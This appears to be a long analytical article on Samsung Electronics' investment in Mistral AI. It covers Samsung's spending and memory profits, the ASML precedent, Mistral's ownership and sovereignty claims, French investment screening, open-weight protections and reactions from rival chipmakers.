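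High memory prices explain much of both results. In the first half of 2026, memory for phones cost Samsung 211% more than its average price in 2025. At that rate, the memory in a phone that cost $40 in 2025 would have cost about $124. Some of this money stays inside the company, because the phone business buys memory from the chip division. Part of the chip division's profit is therefore a cost to the phone business, so the 99.1% slightly exaggerates how much Samsung as a whole gains from high memory prices.

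These results help explain why the chip division leads the Mistral project. It has the money, and a small improvement in its yield would be worth more than almost anything AI could do for phones or televisions.

### Small stakes beside the factory budget

Samsung spends far more on factories than on stakes in AI developers. Between January and September, it invested 56.9 trillion won in buildings and equipment, including 52.8 trillion for chips, according to 박. About 29 trillion won of the total came in the third quarter, slightly more than in the first half. Samsung spent another 41.8 trillion won on research and development.

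The longer plan is larger still. On 29 June, Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026) set out about 2,450 trillion won of investment in South Korea from 2026 to 2040. Some 2,100 trillion won of that is for semiconductors:

- about 1,650 trillion won for a new cluster in Yongin, south of Seoul, and for existing chip sites
- about 400 trillion won for a cluster in Gwangju, in the south-west

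Samsung also plans an HBM plant in the Onyang and Cheonan area and a production line for humanoid robots in Gumi.

The plan is less firm than a budget. Samsung presented it at a government event in the presidential office and calls it a guideline that may change with the market, and the disclosure gives no date for a board decision. The plan averages about 163 trillion won a year. If that covers only buildings and equipment, Samsung would have to invest more than twice as fast as it did in the first nine months of 2026.

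The table compares these sums with €1 billion, the highest figure reported for Samsung's stake in Mistral, which is about 1.56 trillion won.

| Samsung Electronics' spending | Amount in won | €1 billion as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Cash dividend announced with the third-quarter results | 30 trillion | 5.2% |
| Research and development, January to September 2026 | 41.8 trillion | 3.7% |
| Buildings and equipment, January to September 2026 | 56.9 trillion | 2.7% |
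| Average year of the plan to 2040 | 163 trillion | 1.0% |

The dividend figure comes from EconoTimes' *Samsung’s Q3 Operating Profit Tops 100 Trillion Won on Chip Demand* (2026). Samsung spent €1 billion on buildings and equipment about every seven and a half days.

### Further acquisitions and shareholders' concerns

Samsung's managers have said more about buying robot companies than about buying AI developers. Their April remark about acquisitions was about robots, and the June plan added a factory to build them. Samsung raised its stake in Korea's Rainbow Robotics to 35% at the end of 2024. In 2025 it agreed to pay €1.5 billion for FläktGroup, a German maker of cooling and ventilation equipment for data centres and other buildings.

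In both cases Samsung bought control, or close to it. Its stake in Mistral is probably below 5%, which suggests that Samsung wants to work with the company but doesn't plan to run it. The French government would probably also resist a takeover.

Samsung's investors are reportedly worried about its memory profits, which losing its whole investment in Mistral would hardly affect. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a shareholder to object to the deal. A better reason is that Samsung did not disclose the amount it paid or any target for its plants, so shareholders could not judge whether it got good value.

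Kwon takes a more favourable view and sees Samsung's lead role as a sign that it wants to expand beyond chips into AI models and computing infrastructure. Samsung has shown little evidence of this yet. The work it announced with Mistral is for its own plants, and it had no public plans to sell Mistral's models or build data centres with the company.

### A bet on every customer, or a special role for Mistral?

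With these deals, Samsung may be making small investments in all the AI developers that might buy its chips. 박 takes this view and describes the Mistral deal as a way to win future chip customers early. The small sums fit this view, as does the timing, since Samsung approached three rival developers within a year.

The idea that Samsung makes small investments in its customers explains its Anthropic investment well but its Mistral investment badly. If Samsung wanted shares in its most likely customers, OpenAI should have been near the top of the list and Mistral, which needs so little memory, near the bottom. Yet Samsung's 2025 agreement with OpenAI involved no shares, and Samsung led Mistral's round but was only one of many investors in Anthropic's.

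The other reading is that Samsung chose Mistral for a special role. Its lead position supports this, though price partly explains why it led. A third of Mistral's round cost €1 billion, while a third of Anthropic's Series H would have cost about 29 trillion won, more than a quarter of Samsung's record quarterly profit. Mistral was one of the few well-known developers whose round Samsung could lead for a sum that was small relative to its profits.

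The factory project is better evidence because Samsung Electronics announced work with Mistral on the chip division's own data, whereas its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic were about selling chips. But Mistral is a specialist supplier to one very profitable division, not the main AI partner of the whole group. SDS supplies Claude to tens of thousands of people in the group, Google's models run on Samsung's phones, and Nvidia is helping to build the wider AI system for the chip plants.

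Samsung has bought a small stake in a specialist supplier before. In 2012, ASML asked its largest customers to help pay for a new generation of machines that print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Samsung bought 3% of ASML for €503 million and promised another €276 million for research. Intel and TSMC bought shares too, so the investment did not give Samsung exclusive use of the machines. Samsung had sold all its shares by the end of 2023. The Mistral deal looks more like that investment than like a bet on a future customer. The main difference is that Samsung could replace Mistral's models with another developer's, whereas no other company could make ASML's new machines.

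## What a Korean shareholder means for Mistral's independence

Mistral offers customers independence from foreign suppliers, yet a Korean company led its largest funding round. Whether that is a contradiction depends on whether "sovereign" refers to who owns a company, who controls its decisions, or whose technology it depends on. Samsung's investment makes Mistral's ownership slightly less European, gives Samsung no publicly known control, and does not change Mistral's biggest dependence, which is on American processors.

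### What Mistral means by sovereignty

Mistral's sales pitch is about its customers' independence rather than its own. It defines sovereign AI by the customer's control over data, models, computing capacity and working systems, none of which depends on the nationality of Mistral's shareholders. A German bank that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has the same control over it whether Mistral's owners are French or Korean.

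Mistral defines independence in more national terms when it speaks to politicians. On 12 May 2026, Mensch and Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. Herblin-Stoop argued that a local legal entity is not enough to make a cloud service sovereign (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). She said that no foreign entity should control the provider and that its data should never fall under foreign jurisdiction. She mentioned the US Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when the data is in Europe. Mensch added an economic test based on where a company reinvests its revenue in research.

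A small Korean shareholding is compatible with both tests. Herblin-Stoop objected to foreign control, not to foreign shareholders, and Mistral still does much of its research in France.

Mensch also told the inquiry that sovereignty should not mean isolation. He said Europe could not compete in AI without depending on companies from elsewhere, but it could gain leverage over them by making and exporting some digital services of its own. A region that imports all its digital services has nothing to bargain with. He said about a quarter of Mistral's sales were outside Europe. By this standard, selling to a Korean customer strengthens Europe's bargaining position.

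That view is convenient for a company that was looking for money abroad, and Mensch had visited Samsung's chip campus less than six weeks earlier. But ASML is a good example of what he meant. Samsung cannot make its most advanced chips without ASML's machines, so Europe and South Korea depend on each other.

### Who owns Mistral

Mistral had many foreign shareholders before Samsung Electronics invested. Asked whether Americans could buy the company, Mensch said that venture capital firms held less than 30% of it. He said Mistral would have been delighted to have European venture capital investors, but there weren't any, so part of the return on its success goes to the United States.

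The 2026 round brought in more American money as well as Korean. PSG Equity, a co-lead, and Advent, a new shareholder, are both based in Boston. Mistral had also received some Korean money earlier, through Samsung's venture arm and probably through Korelya Capital, a Paris investment firm started with backing from the Korean internet company Naver.

ASML, which is Dutch, probably owns more of Mistral than Samsung does. It put €1.3 billion into the €1.7 billion Series C in September 2025, about three-quarters of the round, and received about 11%. If it had bought nothing in the Series D, the new shares would have diluted its holding as follows:

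11.1% × 18/21 = 9.5%

ASML took part in the Series D, for an undisclosed amount. To keep its 11.1% stake, it would have had to buy 11.1% of the new shares for about €333 million. Assuming it sold nothing, its stake is probably at least 9.5%. Samsung would have needed to invest €2 billion to own 9.5%. If Samsung invested €1 billion, ASML owns at least twice as much of Mistral as Samsung does.

### What ASML received for €1.3 billion

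ASML's investment is the best available guide to how much influence an industrial shareholder gets at Mistral. ASML (2025) announced that it would receive a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, with an advisory role in strategy and technology decisions. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, took the seat.

An adviser can learn a lot about a company's plans and argue against them, but may not be able to stop them. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a French company form that gives shareholders wide freedom to write their own rules, so little can be inferred about the committee's powers from its name. ASML supplied most of the money in its round and announced only an advisory role, though it may have other rights in a private agreement. Samsung probably did not obtain much more with a smaller stake.

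The two companies agreed to explore using AI in ASML's products, research and operations, and possibly to do joint research later. Each ASML machine produces about a terabyte of data a day, according to *ASML CEO*, an interview with chief executive Christophe Fouquet in the Dutch newspaper FD. Fouquet said existing software limited what ASML could do with the data and how quickly it could adjust a machine.

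Progress was slow, and ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 still described the work as exploration. In the same annual report, *Financial performance* quotes Dassen as saying that Mistral's language model helps with software coding and so plays a "pivotal role" in developing ASML's systems. His praise is weak evidence because he sits on Mistral's committee and had to justify the investment to ASML's shareholders.

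By April 2026 the project had more definite tasks. Mistral's page about ASML (Mistral, 2026) lists AI agents that catch software problems early, analysis of machine logs to find the cause of faults, and automatic technical documentation. The page gives no figures for time or money saved, but ASML committed in August to buying computing capacity from Mistral and invested again in September. Both decisions cost money, so they are better signs of satisfaction than Dassen's comment, although as a large shareholder, ASML also has a reason to support Mistral.

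ASML took a much bigger financial risk relative to its profits than Samsung. Its €1.3 billion investment equalled nearly 14% of its 2025 net income, while €1 billion is about 2% of Samsung's net profit for a single quarter.

Fouquet denied that ASML had chosen Mistral because it was European and called the benefit to European sovereignty an extra. In *The Mistral deal*, Van Gerven (2025) doubted that business and politics could be separated so neatly, because helping Europe become more autonomous was itself a good business decision for ASML. Mensch was more relaxed, calling the companies' shared European identity "the cherry on the cake", Gulf Times reported.

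Fouquet, Mensch, Faury and others have since signed an opinion piece calling on European leaders to help develop and expand the next generation of technologies in Europe (*ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet co-signed opinion piece with European technology companies*, published by ASML). This supports van Gerven's view of ASML, but Samsung's investment gives some support to Fouquet's view. Samsung has little reason to care about European autonomy for its own sake, yet it also invested in Mistral and gave it work in the chip industry.

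### Public investors and the summit

The European Commission set up the Scaleup Europe Fund, one of the co-leads, to keep the continent's largest technology companies from having to raise money abroad, according to The Next Web. EQT became its manager in May 2026, so Mistral was one of its early investments. The fund still shared the lead with a Korean company and an American one. With about €5 billion for all of Europe, it could not have paid for many €3 billion rounds alone.

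Two governments also have a direct interest. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, had backed Mistral before and invested again. Luxembourg was already a customer when it became a shareholder in this round. Mensch told the parliamentary inquiry that Mistral had significant contracts to install AI in Luxembourg's central government, and that it did nothing on that scale in France's. The stake lets Luxembourg share in the growth of a company it depends on.

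These public shareholders make Mistral less likely to ignore European interests, but their stakes are too small to block a sale. They would need special rights or the support of other shareholders, and Mistral has announced no such rights.

The French and South Korean governments helped by providing the setting for the signing, and they agreed their own memorandum on AI during the same visit. Both countries want a strong position in AI rather than leave the field to the United States and China, and both have made that case at international AI summits they co-hosted, South Korea in May 2024 and France in February 2025. Neither government announced that South Korea would have a role in running Mistral.

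### French investment screening

French law protects Mistral's independence more strongly than the state's shareholding does. A foreign investor needs the economy minister's approval to take control of a French company in a sensitive field, such as defence or research into critical technologies like AI and semiconductors. The rule would probably cover Mistral on more than one ground, since the company also works for France's armed forces ministry.

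An investor from outside the European Economic Area also needs approval, even without taking control, if it passes 25% of the votes in an unlisted company. Samsung would have stayed well below this threshold even if it had bought the entire €3 billion round, which amounted to about 14.3% of Mistral. It therefore almost certainly did not need approval, unless it obtained contractual rights strong enough to count as control. Mistral's announcement does not mention a review.

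France's foreign investment rules would matter much more if Samsung or another foreign buyer tried to acquire Mistral. France used them in 2020 to stop the American company Teledyne from buying Photonis, a French maker of night-vision components.

Mensch says Mistral refuses offers to buy it and eventually wants to list its shares on a stock exchange. Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that the company was not discussing a listing. If Mistral did list on a regulated European exchange, the threshold at which investors from outside the European Economic Area need approval would fall to 10% of the votes. Samsung could still keep a 5% stake without approval, but it would have less room to increase it.

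### The June 2026 cut-off

Mistral's customers worry most about losing access to a model, and ownership is only one way that can happen. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone who was not American, because the US government had ordered it to on national security grounds. *Dependance Day* (2026), a note by the French government advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, calls this the arrival of the "kill switch" that Europeans had long feared.

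The council gives two earlier examples. In October 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States put him under sanctions. The June decision went further because it applied to the customers of a whole product and used nationality as the test.

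It did not end foreign access to Anthropic's models in general, and Samsung SDS signed its Claude partnership six weeks later. But customers had learned that an American developer could lose the right to serve them without warning, even if it wanted to continue.

The council also warned that putting data and processors in France would not prevent such a cut-off. If a developer keeps control of its model, a government with power over the developer can make it stop the service wherever the machines are.

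South Korea's government has power over Samsung, but Samsung cannot order Mistral to disconnect its customers with a stake of around 5% or less. The French government has much more say over Mistral. Mensch acknowledged that export controls apply to Mistral's defence work because the technology has both civilian and military uses. Samsung therefore depends on French policy more than Mistral's European customers depend on Korean policy.

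### What open weights protect

Downloading a model greatly reduces this risk for Samsung and everyone else, because the developer cannot turn off weights that are on a customer's own machines. Mistral Large 3 is also licensed under Apache 2.0, which neither Mistral nor a new owner could withdraw as long as the user follows its terms. A new owner could still decide not to release the weights of future models.

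The protection covers only the version the customer has. It does not guarantee improvements, security fixes or help from Mistral's engineers, and the customer must supply its own processors. Companies that use Mistral's models on Mistral's servers have much less protection, as the table shows.

| Event | Customer with a downloaded open-weight model | Customer that uses Mistral's servers |
|---|---|---|
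| Samsung sells its shares | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| A new owner stops releasing open weights | Keeps the current version but gets no open successor | Has to accept the new owner's terms when its contract ends |
| Mistral goes out of business | Keeps the model but loses support | May lose the service |
| The United States blocks new Nvidia exports to Europe | Keeps running the model but finds it hard to expand | Probably keeps the service, but capacity grows slowly |

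The last row describes Mistral's main weakness. Its data centres use Nvidia processors, which Taiwan's TSMC manufactures and which contain memory from South Korean and American companies. The United States already restricts sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China. It has no comparable restrictions on sales to France, but Mistral could do little if that changed.

Mensch acknowledged to the inquiry that there were shortages of processors, memory, circuit boards, hard disks and even the helium that chip factories need. An export ban would take effect more slowly than a cut-off of an American model, because the processors Mistral already owns would keep working. But AI companies constantly need new ones, so Mistral would fall far behind within a few years.

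Samsung's stake hardly changes Mistral's reliance on Nvidia, because Samsung cannot supply Nvidia's processors. If Mistral designed its own chip and Samsung made it, Mistral would rely less on Nvidia and more on South Korea. That would still be an improvement, because it would spread the risk across the United States and South Korea.

Nvidia, which supplies Mistral's processors, and Microsoft, a big customer of its data centres, have more practical leverage over Mistral than Samsung does. Either could hurt Mistral badly by changing its own plans. Samsung has already paid for its shares, and if it ended the factory project, Mistral would lose one of more than 125 large customers.

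### Why a Korean chipmaker might want a European supplier

The June restrictions applied to South Korea as well as Europe. A ban on non-Americans covers Samsung's engineers in Hwaseong as much as Airbus's in Toulouse. Samsung also depends on American permission to send certain chipmaking tools to its memory plant in Xi'an, China.

This is a good reason not to build a factory system around a closed American model, but a weaker reason to reject American open-weight models, which a customer can download too. Samsung could still lose access to the next version. The council notes that the US Congress was discussing a bill that might limit the release of the most powerful models' weights. French or EU law could also change, though neither France nor the EU had cut foreign customers off from a commercial AI model in this way.

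Chinese models carry a different risk. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the DeepSeek app for about two months in 2025 because of how it handled users' data. Running downloaded weights on a closed network avoids that problem, but Samsung would still find it hard to prove to its American customers that a Chinese model had no hidden faults.

Mistral gives Samsung another supplier, under a different government, for work that must not be interrupted. Samsung was evidently not trying to avoid all American suppliers, since it uses Nvidia's processors in the same plants and Claude in its offices.

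### South Korea's own AI models

Samsung invested in a French developer while its own government was paying for Korean models. In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry selected five teams to build national foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that companies can adapt. Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research led the teams. The government offered the teams processors, data and help with hiring, and wanted their models to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models.

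Samsung Electronics did not lead a team. A model it adapted from Mistral's weights would not fit the programme either, because developers must train their own models from scratch. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI after its first evaluation. It had found that Naver's model used a component with weights from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The ministry's programme is meant to enable South Korea to make its own models. Samsung needs a different kind of sovereignty. It has to keep its process data private and be sure that the model will keep working, and a foreign open-weight model can meet both needs.

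Rivalry may also have put Samsung off the Korean teams. SK Telecom is a sister company of SK hynix, and LG competes with Samsung in televisions and household appliances, so giving either a role in Samsung's chip plants would be awkward. But rivalry does not explain why Samsung passed over Upstage, a start-up that belongs to neither group. Mistral's larger models and its experience with ASML are more likely reasons.

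South Korea's government does not seem to have considered the Mistral deal disloyal, since President Lee attended the signing. The government wants AI throughout its industry, and it may value better chip production at Samsung more than one extra customer for a Korean model. Samsung's decision still reflected poorly on the national programme, since the country's largest company took its most sensitive AI work abroad.

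### Would rival chipmakers trust Mistral?

If SK hynix hired Mistral to help find the cause of faults in its memory plants, the data would stay on SK hynix's servers, and Samsung's shares would not give Samsung access to it. But Mistral's engineers would learn which data was useful, which methods failed and roughly how long the work took. If the same engineers later worked with Samsung, they could save it weeks of trial and error without copying any files.

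SK hynix might also worry about the information shareholders routinely receive. If Samsung gets Mistral's forecasts or customer lists, it could learn that a rival is starting a large AI project. And if SK hynix and Samsung both needed the same scarce specialists, SK hynix could hardly be sure that Mistral would treat them equally.

Mistral could reduce these risks with separate teams, a ban on reusing what engineers learn, and limits on what it tells Samsung, but it has not announced any such measures. A cautious rival of Samsung could more simply download an open-weight model and adapt it without Mistral's help, which would earn Mistral little or no money. Samsung's stake is therefore more of a problem for Mistral's consulting business than for the spread of its models.

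A supplier can have a chipmaker as a shareholder and keep the trust of other chipmakers, as ASML did. Samsung, Intel and TSMC bought shares in ASML in 2012 that carried no votes except in special circumstances, and ASML went on selling machines to the whole industry. But ASML's customers had no alternative supplier, whereas Samsung's rival SK hynix can easily find another AI supplier.

Samsung's foundry is a less encouraging example. Apple moved production of its phone processors from Samsung to TSMC during the 2010s, and it was widely thought to have done so partly because Samsung was a rival in phones. TSMC has long promised not to compete with its customers. Mistral does not make chips, but Samsung, which does, is now one of its owners.

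ASML has machines in the plants of Samsung's competitors, and it uses Mistral's models to analyse machine logs, among other things. Fouquet has said that ASML runs the models in-house and that its customers' data does not leave the company. If that remains true, Samsung's investment gives it no way to see a competitor's logs.

Mistral AI's funding announcement does not name any of Samsung's chipmaking rivals, such as SK hynix or TSMC, and there is little evidence yet of how they will react. These rivals will probably be happy to use Mistral's open weights but reluctant to give its engineers access. Only a handful of companies make advanced memory or processors, so Mistral would lose few possible customers, though each could have been a large one. Anthropic avoided this problem by taking money from all three big memory makers at once.

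### From making models to renting computers

Some observers think the greater threat to Mistral's independence is that it will stop competing to build the best models. Szczepanski (2026) argues in *Mistral AI* that the company uses sovereignty to turn a technical weakness into a selling point. Its models are less powerful than those of the leading developers, so it concentrates on local installation, integration and control over data.

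Mistral's plans for data centres added to the doubts about its independence. In August 2026 it also announced that it would run other developers' open models on its platform, beginning with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026) describes this as a move from only making models to supplying infrastructure. Customers could use Mistral's models for general tasks and GLM-5.2 for difficult programming. Sending customers to a foreign model for some of the hardest work is awkward for a company that promises an alternative to foreign AI.

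Mistral presents the change as an extension of its belief in open models. It argues that customers who can inspect and adapt a model keep what they build with it. The French Tech Journal dismissed the gloomy reaction as "Euro Doomer Porn" and argued that the most advanced models are not all that matters. Kirk Lepke, a partner at EQT and the Scaleup Europe Fund, told The Next Web that most leading AI companies choose one layer of the business, while Mistral is building models, infrastructure and applications together. He called this the harder path. Lepke was not a neutral observer, since his fund had just invested in Mistral.

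Mensch's figures show why Mistral wants to own computers. He told the inquiry that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $10 billion a year over five years and could bring in about $20 billion a year from AI services. That would leave a gross margin of around 50%, some of which could pay for research. Mistral planned to spend €1 billion on research and development in 2026, more than the roughly €860 million in annual recurring revenue it hoped to reach by December. It cannot keep spending at that rate without investors or a much larger business.

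These figures are a forecast by someone who was asking for more public orders, and they assume that Mistral sells finished AI services. Mensch himself said that basic cloud services such as hosting have very low margins and that a small company cannot grow by selling them. If Mistral mostly rents out processors to Microsoft and others, it may not earn enough to pay for better models.

So far Mistral has kept developing models. It released Large 4 in October, three months after the Microsoft deal, and Mensch said the Series D would pay for bigger and faster models (Kobie, 2026, *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*). The more immediate problem is the Chinese open models that score higher than Large 4 on general tests. Customers can already download them for free and will soon be able to rent them from Mistral.

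The advisory council thinks Europe would take a risk by leaving model development to others and building only applications. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told Bloomberg that technological sovereignty was "not a choice any more", as Gulf Times reported. If Mistral rented out Nvidia processors to run Chinese models, it could still keep its customers' data in Europe. But even if all of Mistral's shareholders were French, Europe would then depend on the United States for the processors and on China for the next model.
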